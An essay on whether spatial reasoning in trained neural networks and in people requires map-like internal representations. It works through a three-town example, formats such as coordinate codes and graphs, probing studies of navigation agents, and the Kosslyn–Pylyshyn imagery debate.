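# Whether learned agents need map-like internal representations for spatial reasoning

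## Content, format and what a trained network stores

Spatial reasoning means working out where things are, including the distance, direction and route between places. People and other animals do it, as do computer programs trained to cross buildings or answer questions about geography. A system that does this reliably must carry information about the layout of places, but researchers disagree about whether that information must be arranged like a map. In the study of animals, the idea of an internal map goes back to the psychologist Edward Tolman's work of 1948. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) examines the question in artificial navigators that the researchers trained themselves.

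"Map-like" has several senses, which need to be sorted out separately. One distinction comes before all of them, and an example with three towns is enough to show it.

### Three towns

Town B lies 3 km east of town A, and town C lies 4 km north of town B. How far is C from A in a straight line, and in which direction?

Someone could just keep those two sentences. Neither mentions both A and C, so a person or a program has to find the sentence about A, notice that the other sentence also mentions B, and combine them. East and north are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the distance between A and C is √(3² + 4²) = 5 km. The direction is the angle whose tangent is 3/4, about 37 degrees east of north.

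Or keep a table of coordinates, with A as the origin:

| Town | km east | km north |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 |

Subtracting A's row from C's gives 3 and 4, and the same theorem and tangent then give the distance and direction from A to C. B isn't needed, because whoever filled in C's row had already combined the two legs.

Or keep a grid, in which neighbouring cells stand for points 1 km apart:

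```
.  .  .  C
.  .  .  .
.  .  .  .
.  .  .  .
A  .  .  B
```

On squared paper, a ruler and a protractor now give both answers without a theorem. A program has no ruler, but it can look up the row and column of each letter, which turns the grid back into the table, or it can step from cell to cell and count. Counting steps along rows and columns gives 7 km. If diagonal steps are allowed at 1.41 km each, the shortest path has three diagonals and one straight step, or about 5.24 km. Neither is the correct distance of 5 km, so the grid's usefulness depends on the procedure that reads it. The grid works better for questions such as whether any town lies within 1 km of B, because a program needs to inspect only the cells next to B, however many towns the grid holds.

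These differences hardly matter with three towns. But if a hundred towns form a chain, with each sentence linking one town to the next, working out where the last town lies relative to the first takes 99 sentences, or just two rows of the table. Writing out the distance between every pair in advance would take 4,950 sentences. The table can be harder to correct, though. If a new survey puts B 4 km east of A, with C still 4 km due north of B, only one number in the sentences changes, because they give C's position relative to B. In the table, two rows need correcting.

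### Content and format

The content of a representation is what it conveys about the world, for example that B lies 3 km east of A. Its format is how it expresses that content, such as in a sentence, a pair of coordinates or a pattern on a surface. The representations of the three towns differ only in format.

Larkin and Simon (1987) provided more exact terms in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. Two representations are informationally equivalent if each can be reconstructed from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, every inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other. The sentences, the table and the grid are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent. Their informational equivalence depends partly on the towns happening to fit the grid. A town 3.4 km east of A would fall between two cells, and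 the grid would lose the extra 400 metres. Larkin and Simon also argued that the difficulty of an inference depends as much on the available procedures as on the stored data, and the miscounted grid supports this.

Their analysis covered representations on paper. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) recounts that Simon had hoped the same idea would settle a 1970s debate over whether the mind contains anything like images. But applying the idea to the inside of a brain or a computer takes care, because nobody looks at an internal state and sees a sentence or a chart. *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023) therefore defines internal formats in terms of vehicles, the physical states that carry content, such as voltage ranges in a computer or firing rates in a brain. On this account, a format consists of the values that the vehicles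 can take and the ways in which a change in one constrains the others. Those facts determine which operations the system can perform on its contents, and which of them it can perform with little computation.

One of their examples concerns social rank rather than space. Female baboons behave as though they track a rank order among families and a second one within each family, and they seem surprised by recordings in which a low-ranking female challenges a higher one. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp suggested that the animals hold this information in something like a family tree. A list of separate statements ("X outranks Y", "X outranks Z") could hold the same facts, but one change of rank would then require many edits, whereas moving one branch of a tree changes all the relations at once. Agreement about the content therefore leaves open the question of its format. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani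 accept this but regard the comparison with drawn trees as a rough aid at best.

### What a learned agent is

A learned agent is a program that chooses actions and gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most current learned agents are neural networks. A network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the network's outputs score better. The values that the units produce for a particular input are called activations. After training, the weights usually stay the same, while the activations change with every input.

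A good example is the navigator that Wijmans and colleagues built, a simulated cylinder 20 cm across that starts each trial somewhere in a virtual copy of a real house. It has no camera. Its inputs are the coordinates of a goal and its own position and heading, all relative to the starting point. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. During training it received rewards only for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

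This agent also has a recurrent memory, meaning a set of activations that the network carries over from one step to the next. The design is a standard one, the long short-term memory or LSTM:

(hₜ, cₜ) = LSTM(oₜ, (hₜ₋₁, cₜ₋₁))

Here oₜ is the input at step t, and h and c are the two lists of numbers that make up the memory. At each step the network updates the memory by combining it with the new input. The memory starts empty in every trial, and the design reserves no part of it for a map. Any plan of the house found there comes from the trained weights and the steps the agent has taken in that trial.

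Language models, the networks behind chatbots, work differently. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer revises a list of activations for every token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the stack of activations at one token, which researchers call the residual stream, as the model's running state for that token. To extend a text, the model runs again for each new token, and the activations at each position can draw on those at earlier positions.

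A network can therefore store layout in its weights or in its activations. Any information a language model retains about the position of Paris is stored in its weights and shows up in its activations when the word appears. The blind navigator keeps any information about a particular house in its memory activations and loses it at the end of the trial.

### Reading activations and changing them

None of these numbers comes with a label. The commonest tool for interpreting them is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits after training in order to predict some quantity:

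estimated km north = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are activations. The researcher chooses the w's and b that give the smallest error on places with known positions, then tests the formula on places left out of the fitting. A probe can also sort cases into classes. The blind navigator has no collision sensor, yet a linear classifier on its memory could detect whether the last action had ended in a collision, with 98% accuracy on new data, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten of the 3,072 memory units were enough for 96%. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) plots places left out of the fitting along the latitude and longitude directions that a probe found in one layer of the language model Llama-2-70b.

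A linear probe computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it would do badly at reading distances even from a flawless coordinate table. If a town moved steadily from west to east through a fixed point A, its distance from A would fall and then rise, but any weighted sum of its coordinates would only rise, only fall or stay constant. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports roughly this pattern in a language model. A linear probe could recover the coordinates of places from the activations, but a linear probe for the distance between two places, fitted to their combined activations, reached an R² of only 0.20 (1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). A low score may mean that the information is missing, or that it is present but calculating the distance still requires squaring and taking a square root. A high score is also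 limited as evidence, chiefly because the network may not use the information the probe finds.

Researchers test whether a network uses the information it stores through causal interventions, in which they change or delete activations during a run and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Lincroft and colleagues explain one version, activation patching, with two landmarks. A language model completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum sentence, replacing the activation at one layer and one token with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer switches to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the switch in that setting. If the answer stays the same, the relevant information was elsewhere.

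The three towns would allow a sharper test. If a probe finds C's coordinates in a network, a researcher could overwrite them so that C is 8 km north of B. A network that computes distances and directions from those coordinates should then place C about 8.5 km from A, at about 21 degrees east of north.

### What "must" could mean

The claim that a spatial reasoner must have a map can mean at least three things, each of which requires different evidence.

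Strictly, the claim that agents need map-like representations means that no other format would work. Only a proof could establish this, and one working counterexample refutes it. The claim is already doubtful as a claim about format, since two sentences and some school trigonometry gave the right answer for A and C. The existing proofs are about content. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals, including multi-step goals, must have learned a predictive model of its environment. It also gives a procedure for extracting that model from the agent's policy, the rule that links situations to actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that master fewer goals, with an error that shrinks faster as the goals get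 longer. These are strong results, but the original extraction procedure uses only the agent's behavior, so two agents that always acted alike would yield the same model even if one stored sentences and the other a grid.

A more practical claim is that other formats would be too inefficient, or would fail in places that training didn't cover. Testing it requires comparing agents that store the same content in different formats, and measuring steps, memory, training data and success in new places. A control experiment by Wijmans and colleagues provides indirect evidence. When they trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths, reached the goal every time in that house, and never reached it in a new one. This doesn't show that only a map would have transferred, and the agents that did cope with new houses had also learned to follow walls.

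The weakest claim is that training tends to produce maps. Testing it requires probing trained networks to find what they store and intervening to find what matters, across enough networks and tasks to establish a tendency. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that mapping may be a "natural solution" to navigation. In their appendix, however, they report no conclusive evidence that a floor plan could be decoded from the memory of agents that also had a depth camera. They conjecture that agents build maps only when the task rules out easier solutions. That may be right, but the failure to decode a floor plan is weak evidence that none is stored. A decoder can miss information that is present, as a linear probe can with distance. Even if training always produced maps, some other format might work as well.

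The best-known case against internal maps as a requirement comes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who was writing about human mental imagery rather than trained networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* characterises such imagery as experience that resembles perception but occurs without the appropriate external stimulus. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, defended what he called a null hypothesis, that thinking in images uses the same form of representation as any other thinking and differs only in content, which includes how things would look. On that view, someone who "sees" town C up and to the right of A may have a representation no more picture-like than the two sentences.

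The logical part of the argument applies to networks well enough, since a code for a longer distance need not itself be longer, whether in a brain or a computer. The experimental part is harder to apply because it relies on how long people took to press a button after being told to imagine a map, and on how those times changed with the instructions. The blind navigator takes no verbal instructions and reports no imagery. However, researchers can read and overwrite every number in its memory, which nobody could do with Pylyshyn's subjects.

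## What "map-like" can mean

Tolman proposed cognitive maps in 1948 as an alternative to the view that a rat learns a maze as a chain of responses to stimuli. In his account, the animal builds a tentative map of routes, paths and relations between places from what it senses, and this map determines what it does next. He said little about the map's form, except that some maps would be narrow strips and others broad and comprehensive.

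In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In 1978, O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel made a much more specific proposal about maps, that the hippocampus records landmarks and goals in a Euclidean coordinate system, independently of where the animal is. William Warren has since argued that people's knowledge of layout is closer to a graph, in which links join places that have no shared coordinates, while Peer and colleagues think that brains use both coordinate systems and graphs.

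"Cognitive map" can refer to quite different formats, and the field's other terms are no more consistent. Parra-Barrero, Vijayabaskaran and colleagues (2023), in *A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience*, point out that "guidance" first meant approaching a single landmark or keeping a fixed distance from it. Later researchers used it to mean finding a goal from the arrangement of several landmarks.

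### Five formats

The five formats below are either arguably map-like or usually contrasted with map-like formats. They are listed from the most built-in spatial structure to none.

A **topographic display** is a physical surface on which neighbouring points stand for neighbouring places. Paper maps are one example. Parts of the visual cortex are another, since light from neighbouring points in the visual field produces activity at neighbouring points on the cortex. Such a surface makes it easy to answer questions about neighbourhood and shape, such as whether a road crosses a border, because the answer depends only on which points are next to each other. Vague positions are harder to represent, since marking town C as "somewhere north of B" means putting it at some definite distance. Empty countryside also takes up as much surface as a crowded city of the same area.

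To find a topographic display, a researcher has to measure where the units physically are and show that neighbouring units respond to neighbouring places. To show that the system uses the display, the researcher has to show that damaging one patch impairs the system's information about one region. This sense of "map" hardly applies to most artificial networks. The order of the blind navigator's 3,072 memory units, for example, is arbitrary, because shuffling the units and their weights to match would leave its behaviour exactly the same.

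**Functional space.** Here a program treats a data structure as a space without laying it out as one. Take the grid of the three towns, with four columns and five rows, both numbered from zero at A's corner. A program might store each cell at this address:

address = 4 × row + column

Town B, in row 0 and column 3, gets address 3. The cell 1 km north of B gets address 7. Address 4 is next to B's in memory, but it belongs to the cell 1 km north of A, more than 3 km from B. The program can still find B's northern neighbour in one step, by adding 4, so questions about neighbours still take little computation. The drawback is memory, since the array needs 20 cells to store three towns, or 1,271 if the spacing shrinks to 100 metres.

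Evidence for a functional space would have to come from how a program operates on an array, for example if the number of steps between two places grew with the distance between them, and if blocking the cells in between interfered with the movement. The array alone isn't enough, because a program can jump directly from A to C without passing through the cells in between. Pylyshyn considered the notion of functional space empty for roughly this reason, since a merely functional "space" can have whatever properties a theorist wants.

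In a **coordinate code**, an internal state gives each place a position in one shared frame. Distances and directions between any two places are then easy to compute and always consistent with one another. For 100 towns on a flat plain, 200 numbers determine the distance between every pair. But the code represents partial knowledge poorly. If an agent knows only that town D is 2 km from town C, D could be anywhere on a circle around C, which a single pair of coordinates can't express. Searching is also slow without an extra index, because finding every town within 1 km of B requires checking every town's coordinates.

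To show that an agent has a map-like representation, a researcher would need to find positions for many places in the same frame and show that changing one of them has the right effects. Moving town B in the representation should change its distance and direction from every other town, including towns that never appeared with B in training.

A **cognitive graph** joins places with links, which may carry labels such as "3 km" or "turn left". Following a familiar route is easy, and so is correcting one link. Relating two places with no direct link is harder, because the agent has to work through a chain of links and the errors add up. If the links carry no distances or directions, the agent can't work out a shortcut over unfamiliar ground.

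A graph can also store distances that are geometrically impossible. Suppose its labels give straight-line distances of 3 km from A to B, 4 km from B to C, and 12 km from A to C. No three points can have these distances, because going from A to C through B would take only 7 km. A coordinate table can't contain this error. Distance judgements that consistently break the rules of geometry are therefore some evidence for a graph, though errors in reading accurate coordinates could also produce them. Better evidence would be errors or delays that grow with the number of links rather than with the distance on the ground.

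A **structured description** is a symbolic encoding built from reusable parts that stand for things without sharing their spatial arrangement. The two sentences about the towns are an example. Because the format has no spatial structure, it is the most flexible of the five. It can easily express "No town lies north of C" or "D is north of B or west of it". However, the agent must infer any relation the description doesn't state. To find such a description in a network, a researcher would look for the same internal state standing for "B" in different facts, and for another that stands for "east of". Swapping the states for A and B should then turn "B is east of A" into "A is east of B".

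An agent may reach its goal without any of these. Parra-Barrero and colleagues distinguish five basic ways of reaching a goal. The simplest is to head for something visible there. Others are to hold an angle to a local signal such as a smell or the sun, to follow a path, or to travel a remembered distance in a remembered direction. The most complex uses several landmarks, as when a rodent finds its burrow at the midpoint between three trees. Even this requires knowing only where the burrow is relative to the trees, not the layout of the whole area. An agent's success at reaching goals is therefore poor evidence that it uses any particular format.

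### Kosslyn's definition and Sloman's

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, the best-known defender of picture-like mental images, defines "depictive" representation in a way that covers the first two formats. Each portion of the representation must correspond to a portion of the object, and the distances between portions, measured in the representation's own space, must preserve the distances between the corresponding portions of the object.

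Whether an array is depictive depends on how the program measures distance in the representation's own space, and the programmer can choose that measure freely. Measured with a ruler on paper, A, B and C are 3, 4 and 5 squares apart, so the grid satisfies the definition. A program that counts steps along rows and columns gets 3, 4 and 7 from the same grid, which does not satisfy the definition under that measure.

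Aaron Sloman's 1971 criterion for distinguishing "analogical" representations from sentences is easier to satisfy. Parts of the representation must stand for parts of the thing represented, and properties or relations of those parts must correspond to properties or relations of the thing's parts. The relations needn't be distances, so a metro diagram that keeps the stations in order could qualify even if all its spacing is wrong.

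Pylyshyn objected that parts stand for parts in any compositional system, that is, any system that builds complex representations out of simpler ones by fixed rules. That seems right, but it doesn't address the requirement about relations. The sentence "B lies 3 km east of A" has one part for B and another for A, but nobody would call it a picture. The order of the names doesn't correspond to the direction between the towns, since "A lies 3 km west of B" states the same fact with the names reversed. Kosslyn's definition, too, separates pictures from sentences almost entirely by its clause about distances.

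### Whether maps have syntax and truth conditions

Philosophers who study ordinary printed maps have made it hard to maintain a simple contrast between maps and symbols.

Elisabeth Camp begins *Thinking with maps* (2007) by complaining that philosophers model thought almost entirely on language, though people use maps, charts and diagrams all the time. In *Why Maps are Not Propositional* (2018), she treats simple maps as compositional. For example, the same names and positions can make a great many seating charts, and each chart's meaning follows by rule from which name is where. In that sense maps have a syntax. Their markers can also be as arbitrary as words, and often are words.

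Maps, like sentences, have truth conditions, and Camp sets out two proposals for what these are. In one, Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi (1999) treated each region of a map as a name for a region of the world, and each colour as a predicate. The blue on a map is true if every blue region stands for somewhere with water and every other region stands for somewhere without it. The whole map is true if all its colours are. Regions that touch or contain one another on the map must stand for regions that do the same in the world, but the rules don't constrain distance. A true map printed on rubber would therefore still be true after being stretched, but it would not meet Kosslyn's definition.

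Ian Pratt (1993) instead analysed a map as a list of pairs, each made up of a symbol and a location:

(symbol X, location (x, y)) is true if the thing X stands for is at the place (x, y) stands for

The map is true if every pair is true and the map omits nothing of the kinds it marks. Without the second condition, this account also describes the coordinate table of the three towns. Both proposals concern only what Gabriel Greenberg calls a map's cartographic content, the way it distributes objects and properties over some geography, not any political meaning the map may have.

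Maps, like sentences, have parts, rules of combination, and truth conditions. Michael Rescorla's *Predication and cartographic representation* (2009) argues that maps still aren't just sentences in another notation, because their blank areas carry meaning. If a map uses a marker for mountains, it represents places without the marker as having no mountains. The sentence "A is mountainous" doesn't in general imply anything about B. Putting a marker on a map must therefore be a different operation from attaching a predicate to a name.

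Camp is less convinced. Someone sketching the way to a party might draw a petrol station next to a McDonald's, just before an important left turn, and nobody would conclude that it was the only petrol station on the route. People also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out, so the difference may lie in what readers expect rather than in the format. The dots in the three-town grid are ambiguous in the same way, since they could mean "no town here" or "nobody has looked".

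Her own reasons are different. A marker on a map can only mean that something is at that location, so a map can't convey that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun without placing that person somewhere, however loosely. A sentence can convey this without giving a location. Reordering the words in a sentence can also change its meaning, as in "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob", and she has been unable to construct anything comparable in a map.

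Maps also differ from sentences in how they are updated. It is physically impossible to move one marker on a paper map without also changing its relations to all the others. With a set of sentences, someone can correct one and forget to correct the rest. Camp thinks Pratt's list of pairs has the same weakness as sentences, and so misdescribes maps.

This last step seems hasty. If B's entry changes from (3, 0) to (4, 0), the list has no separate record of B's distance from C that could become outdated. That problem arises only if someone has also written down the distances. Automatic updating also isn't always correct. In the earlier example of a new survey, moving only B's marker would have left C in the wrong place.

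Camp writes mainly about physical maps, but a footnote extends the idea to computers and brains. There, she suggests, the elements must be related so that operating on them automatically makes a matching change in what they represent. A functional space could meet that condition, and arguably so could a coordinate code.

In *Cognitive maps and the language of thought* (2009), Rescorla discusses navigation models from robotics that compute over maps with geometric rather than logical structure. He takes them to show that reasoning doesn't need sentences. In *Mapping content* (2025), Schwartz and Fresco likewise argue that the cognitive maps of mammals are unlike beliefs and desires.

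A representation can therefore be both map-like and symbolic. A map can consist of arbitrary symbols, combined by rule, and can be true or false. It differs from a sentence in how it expresses a relation. A map uses the positions of its markers, while a sentence uses a word such as "east". So researchers can't rule out a map because they find discrete, reusable parts inside a network, or rule out symbols because they find coordinates.

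### Hard cases

Suppose an agent stores only the distances between the three towns: 3 from A to B, 4 from B to C, and 5 from A to C. This list has the format of a graph, with a distance on every link but no directions or positions. Yet a standard technique called multidimensional scaling can recover almost all the information in the coordinate table from these distances.

With three towns, school algebra is enough. Put A at (0, 0) and B at (3, 0), and call C's position (x, y). The other two distances give

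x² + y² = 25

(x − 3)² + y² = 16

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 6x − 9 = 9, so x = 3. Then y² = 16, so y is 4 or −4. The first solution is the original layout and the second is its mirror image.

For longer lists, one version of the method computes a number for every pair of towns i and j, using a fixed town A as the origin:

gᵢⱼ = ½ (dᵢA² + dⱼA² − dᵢⱼ²)

Each d is a distance from the list. The number gᵢⱼ equals the product of the two towns' east coordinates plus the product of their north coordinates. For B and C it is ½ (9 + 25 − 16) = 9, which matches 3 × 3 + 0 × 4. A standard matrix calculation then finds coordinates that produce all these numbers. If the towns lie on a plane, two coordinates per town are enough, so we can also tell from the list that the country is flat.

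The list doesn't determine which way the layout faces, because rotating or flipping the whole plan leaves every distance unchanged. An agent with only the list could work out that B and C are 53 degrees apart as seen from A, but it wouldn't know which way to set off. Knowing that B is due east of A and that C is north of the line between A and B would be enough to tell it.

A list of distances between pairs of places can carry nearly all the content of a map without being in a map's format, which makes it hard to identify the format from the content. If a researcher applies multidimensional scaling to a network's distance estimates and gets a good plan of Europe, the estimates contain the plan, but the coordinates may exist only in the researcher's analysis.

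A hash table, a common way for programs to store entries under names, raises a different difficulty. The program scrambles the letters of a name into a number and uses that number as the memory address. If the entries are coordinates of cities, those for Paris might sit next to those for Lima and far from those for Versailles, so the table is not a topographic display. It isn't a functional space either, because the program can't step from Paris to whatever lies beside it on the ground. But it is a coordinate code, because two lookups and a short calculation give the distance between any two cities, and changing one city's entry changes its spatial relations to all the others. It is also a symbolic encoding, because it consists of names and numerals. The same structure can therefore satisfy two of the five definitions, and it would be a mistake to insist that it fits only one.

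The hippocampal place cells that O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported are harder to classify. Each fires mainly in one part of the animal's surroundings, so the cells active at a given moment indicate where the animal is. But neighbouring cells in the hippocampus need not represent neighbouring places, so the cells don't form a topographic display. Their preferred locations also change from one environment to another, so any coordinates would have to be specific to one environment.

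It is unclear whether place cells form a coordinate code. A researcher who knows each cell's preferred location can estimate the animal's position from the firing, but this doesn't show that the rest of the brain can calculate the distance and direction between two places from the same activity. The cells might equally serve as the nodes of a graph, with connections between those whose places the animal has visited one after the other. Knowing which computations use place cells to guide behaviour would distinguish a coordinate code from a graph, but Parra-Barrero and colleagues note that neuroscientists know much less about these computations than about how place cells cover an environment, which they know a great deal about.

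## What the mental imagery experiments show about format

Psychologists have tried to study such computations in people by timing them. If people move through an internal space to get from one remembered place to another, greater distances should take longer, whereas if they only look up entries in a list, distance shouldn't matter. From the 1970s on, timing experiments persuaded many psychologists that mental images have a spatial layout, but Zenon Pylyshyn argued for decades that the experiments didn't show this.

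### Scanning an imagined island

In 1973 Stephen Kosslyn found that people took longer to shift their attention over longer distances across an imagined object, for example from the motor of a speedboat to its anchor rather than to its porthole. But the anchor was also farther down the list of parts, so someone running through a list would be slower too. In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978) tried to separate the effect of distance from the effect of the number of parts. In their first experiment, 12 students studied rows of three letters on a line about 20 cm long. With their eyes closed, they focused on one end of the imagined line, then moved to a named letter and reported whether it was a capital. They took longer when the letter was farther away and when there were more letters on the way, and neither effect depended on the other.

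In their second experiment, which became the famous one, eleven students learned a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks, including a hut, a well and a rock. Each of the 21 pairs of landmarks was a different distance apart. The students redrew the map from memory until every landmark was within 0.64 cm of its true position. On each trial they pictured the whole map, focused on a named landmark and heard a second word. If that word named something on the island, they imagined a black speck flying there in a straight line, as fast as they could while still "seeing" it, and pressed a button when it arrived. The average times for the 21 pairs rose almost linearly with distance on the map (correlation 0.97).

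Two more groups of 11 learned the same map. One group only had to decide quickly whether the second landmark was on the map, with no instruction to consult their mental image, and the correlation fell to 0.09. The other group mentally zoomed in on the first landmark until the rest of the island was out of view, and had to "see" the second landmark before answering. Nobody mentioned scanning or a speck to this group, yet the correlation was 0.89.

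Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that images preserve distances much as perception does. They called an image "quasi-pictorial" and noted that it isn't an object, so it has no literal length. They also considered whether a graph with empty nodes marking off the longer distances could produce the same times. They rejected this because the group that made quick decisions should then have been slower for distant landmarks too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because deciding whether the island has a rock requires only a list of seven names, so those students had no reason to use a graph even if they had one.

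The straight line itself is easy to get without any internal space. Suppose the time to respond is

t = t₀ + d/v

where d is the distance on the map, v is the speed of the imagined speck, and t₀ covers hearing the word and pressing the button. Someone with the coordinate table of the three towns could work out that the distances are 3, 4 and 5 km, choose a speed of 5 km per second, and wait 0.6, 0.8 or 1 second before pressing. The correlation would be perfect, though nothing had travelled anywhere. People obviously don't do this arithmetic consciously, but they may not need to. A rough sense of which landmarks are farther apart, and of how long a moving speck would take, might be enough.

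### Tacit knowledge

Pylyshyn's explanation runs along these lines, and he introduces it with colours. Imagine a yellow filter overlapping a blue one. What colour is the overlap? Many people consult an image to answer, and Pylyshyn asks why they see that colour when they could make the overlap any colour they liked. The format of the image can't be forcing the answer, so it must come from what they remember or believe about filters. Indeed, people who don't know how filters combine usually get it wrong. (The answer is green, although yellow and blue lights make white.)

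His other example is a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after the sequence long-short-long-short. An engineer could take the box apart and never find the reason, because the pattern comes from what the pulses stand for. They are Morse code for English words, which follow the spelling rule "i before e except after c". The same box would produce a different pattern if it were transmitting another language.

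On this view, the island experiment resembles the box. People asked to imagine a speck crossing a map recreate what they would see if a real speck crossed a real map, and real specks take longer over longer distances. Imagining a speck that took the same time over every distance would be a mistake, like imagining a proper performance of the *Minute Waltz* that lasted ten seconds. Pylyshyn (1979) similarly argued that even if people imagined heavy objects speeding up more slowly than light ones, nobody would conclude that some images weigh more than others.

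The knowledge involved is tacit, so people can have it without being able to state it. It is knowledge of how things would look, not of psychology. None of the island students reported suspecting the hypothesis, even when the experimenters explained it afterwards. This is good evidence that they weren't trying to please anyone, but they could know how moving specks behave without guessing the hypothesis.

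Pylyshyn proposed testing for cognitive penetrability to distinguish tacit knowledge from a fixed mechanism. The experimenter changes what people believe about the imagined situation, or how they understand the task, and checks whether the results change in a way that fits the new belief. For example, if the colour someone sees in their image comes from tacit knowledge, teaching them about filters should change it. If the effect changes, a fixed property of the image can't be the whole explanation. An unchanged effect is harder to interpret, because the cause might still be a stubborn belief, or a mechanism in vision or memory rather than in imagery.

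Pylyshyn describes two experiments, published in 1981, that applied the test to scanning. In the first, he and Liam Bannon showed people a real map with lights at the target places. As one light came on, another went out. The participants then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the newly lit place. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the lights.

One could object that a light switching on gives people no reason to scan, which was Pylyshyn's point. The second experiment is harder to dismiss on those grounds. People again memorised a map, focused on one place in their image and heard the name of another, but this time they had to give the compass direction from the second place back to the first. They therefore had to consult the layout and take up the viewpoint of the second place, as in the original experiment, but the task did not emphasise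 the journey between the two. Distance again had no effect on their response times.

Kosslyn could accept both results, since he and his colleagues had already concluded that distance affects times only when people scan. But if people scan when a task seems to call for it and jump when it doesn't, the correlation of 0.97 mostly reflects how they imagine a moving speck. The experiments undermine the argument from scanning times to a display, but they don't rule out a display, because even a real surface can be read without scanning across it. A nerve cell connected to two distant patches of cortex, for example, could respond to both at once.

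Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that the rates at which people scanned mental images and visible displays were highly correlated. If this means that people who scan visible displays quickly also scan imagined ones quickly, an explanation based on tacit knowledge must assume that people know roughly how fast they themselves scan, as well as that longer distances take longer. They could conceivably have learned this from a lifetime of looking at things. The correlation also fits a shared mechanism for moving attention at least as well as it fits a shared format.

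Tacit knowledge can explain almost any resemblance between imagining and seeing, which is a weakness of the account. It can even explain the results from the students who zoomed in, since anyone looking closely at a real map would have to move across it to find the next landmark. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) doubted that it was an explanation at all and complained that Pylyshyn's own theory was unclear. Pylyshyn had partly conceded this. His 2002 article defended the null hypothesis that imagery uses the same form of representation as other thinking, but he admitted there that he didn't really believe it. He claimed that nobody had yet managed to say what was different about images.

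### Mental rotation

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional objects and asked whether the two objects were the same apart from their orientation. In half of the pairs, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. The time people took increased linearly with the angle between the objects, whether the rotation was in the plane of the page or in depth. Most people feel as though they turn one object in their mind until it lines up with the other.

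In 1981 Pylyshyn treated rotation like scanning and wrote that people's beliefs and goals could influence both. By 2002 he called rotation robust, probably not open to such influence, and not straightforwardly explained by tacit knowledge. The later view is more plausible because the speck experiment asked people to imagine a journey, while Shepard and Metzler asked only whether two objects were the same. If people mentally rotated one of the objects anyway, they presumably did so because it helped them answer.

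Pylyshyn's later explanation appeals to the computation that the task requires. In paper-folding experiments, people see a flat sheet with two arrows on it and say whether the arrows would meet if the sheet were folded up. They take longer when the folding involves more steps. Pylyshyn compares this to finding the fourth letter after M. Most people have to go through N, O and P, because they have memorised only which letter comes next. Similarly, they know what one fold does, so they have to apply that knowledge four times to work out four folds. On this account, the delay comes from how their knowledge is organised and doesn't require a mental picture of the paper.

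Rotation needs a little more mathematics. Take a flat figure stored as a list of corner points. Turning it anticlockwise by an angle θ moves each point (x, y) to

x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

A quarter turn about town A, for example, takes town C from (3, 4) to (−4, 3). A computer can turn a figure by 170 degrees as quickly as by 10, so a coordinate list doesn't by itself explain why people slow down. But suppose that the brain can turn only one part at a time, and only by a small angle δ, before it has to repeat the operation. If the figure has n parts and each operation takes a time c, then

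time = t₀ + c × n × θ/δ

Here the time rises linearly with the angle, as Shepard and Metzler found. The slope also grows with the number of parts in the figure. If a whole picture turned rigidly on an internal screen, the slope should be the same for simple and complicated figures.

Pylyshyn's evidence favours the view that people mentally rotate figures part by part. In experiments he published in 1979, people judged whether a test figure, shown at various angles, was embedded in a figure they had seen before. The apparent speed of rotation depended on how complex the figure was and how hard the comparison was. Pylyshyn also cites Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter, who tracked people's eyes in 1976 and saw them look back and forth between the two objects, checking distinctive features. With simpler flat figures that had an obvious landmark, Julian Hochberg and Leslie Gellman found no effect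 of angle.

All this counts against a rigid picture turning at a constant speed, but less against pictures in general, since a brain might redraw a picture piece by piece. Pylyshyn also doesn't establish why the turns must be small. He says there are probably good reasons to do with computational resources, and points to a proposal by David Marr and Keith Nishihara for a mechanism that turns one corner of a figure at a time. He assumes a step size that fits the result, which is close to what he accuses Kosslyn of doing with functional space.

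A philosophical essay, *Mapping the Mental Image*, describes a better argument for a picture-like format. If a description had separate entries for an object's shape and its orientation, people could compare the shapes alone, and the angle between the objects wouldn't affect how long they took. A picture can't show a shape without showing it at some orientation, so perhaps the delay occurs because the format is picture-like. But the argument assumes that the brain can easily produce a description of shape that is independent of orientation, and mirror images make this hard. An object and its mirror image have the same distances between all their parts, just as the distances between the three towns fit two mirror-image layouts. Telling them apart requires information that distinguishes left from right, and lining the objects up is one way to get it.

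### Displays in the visual cortex

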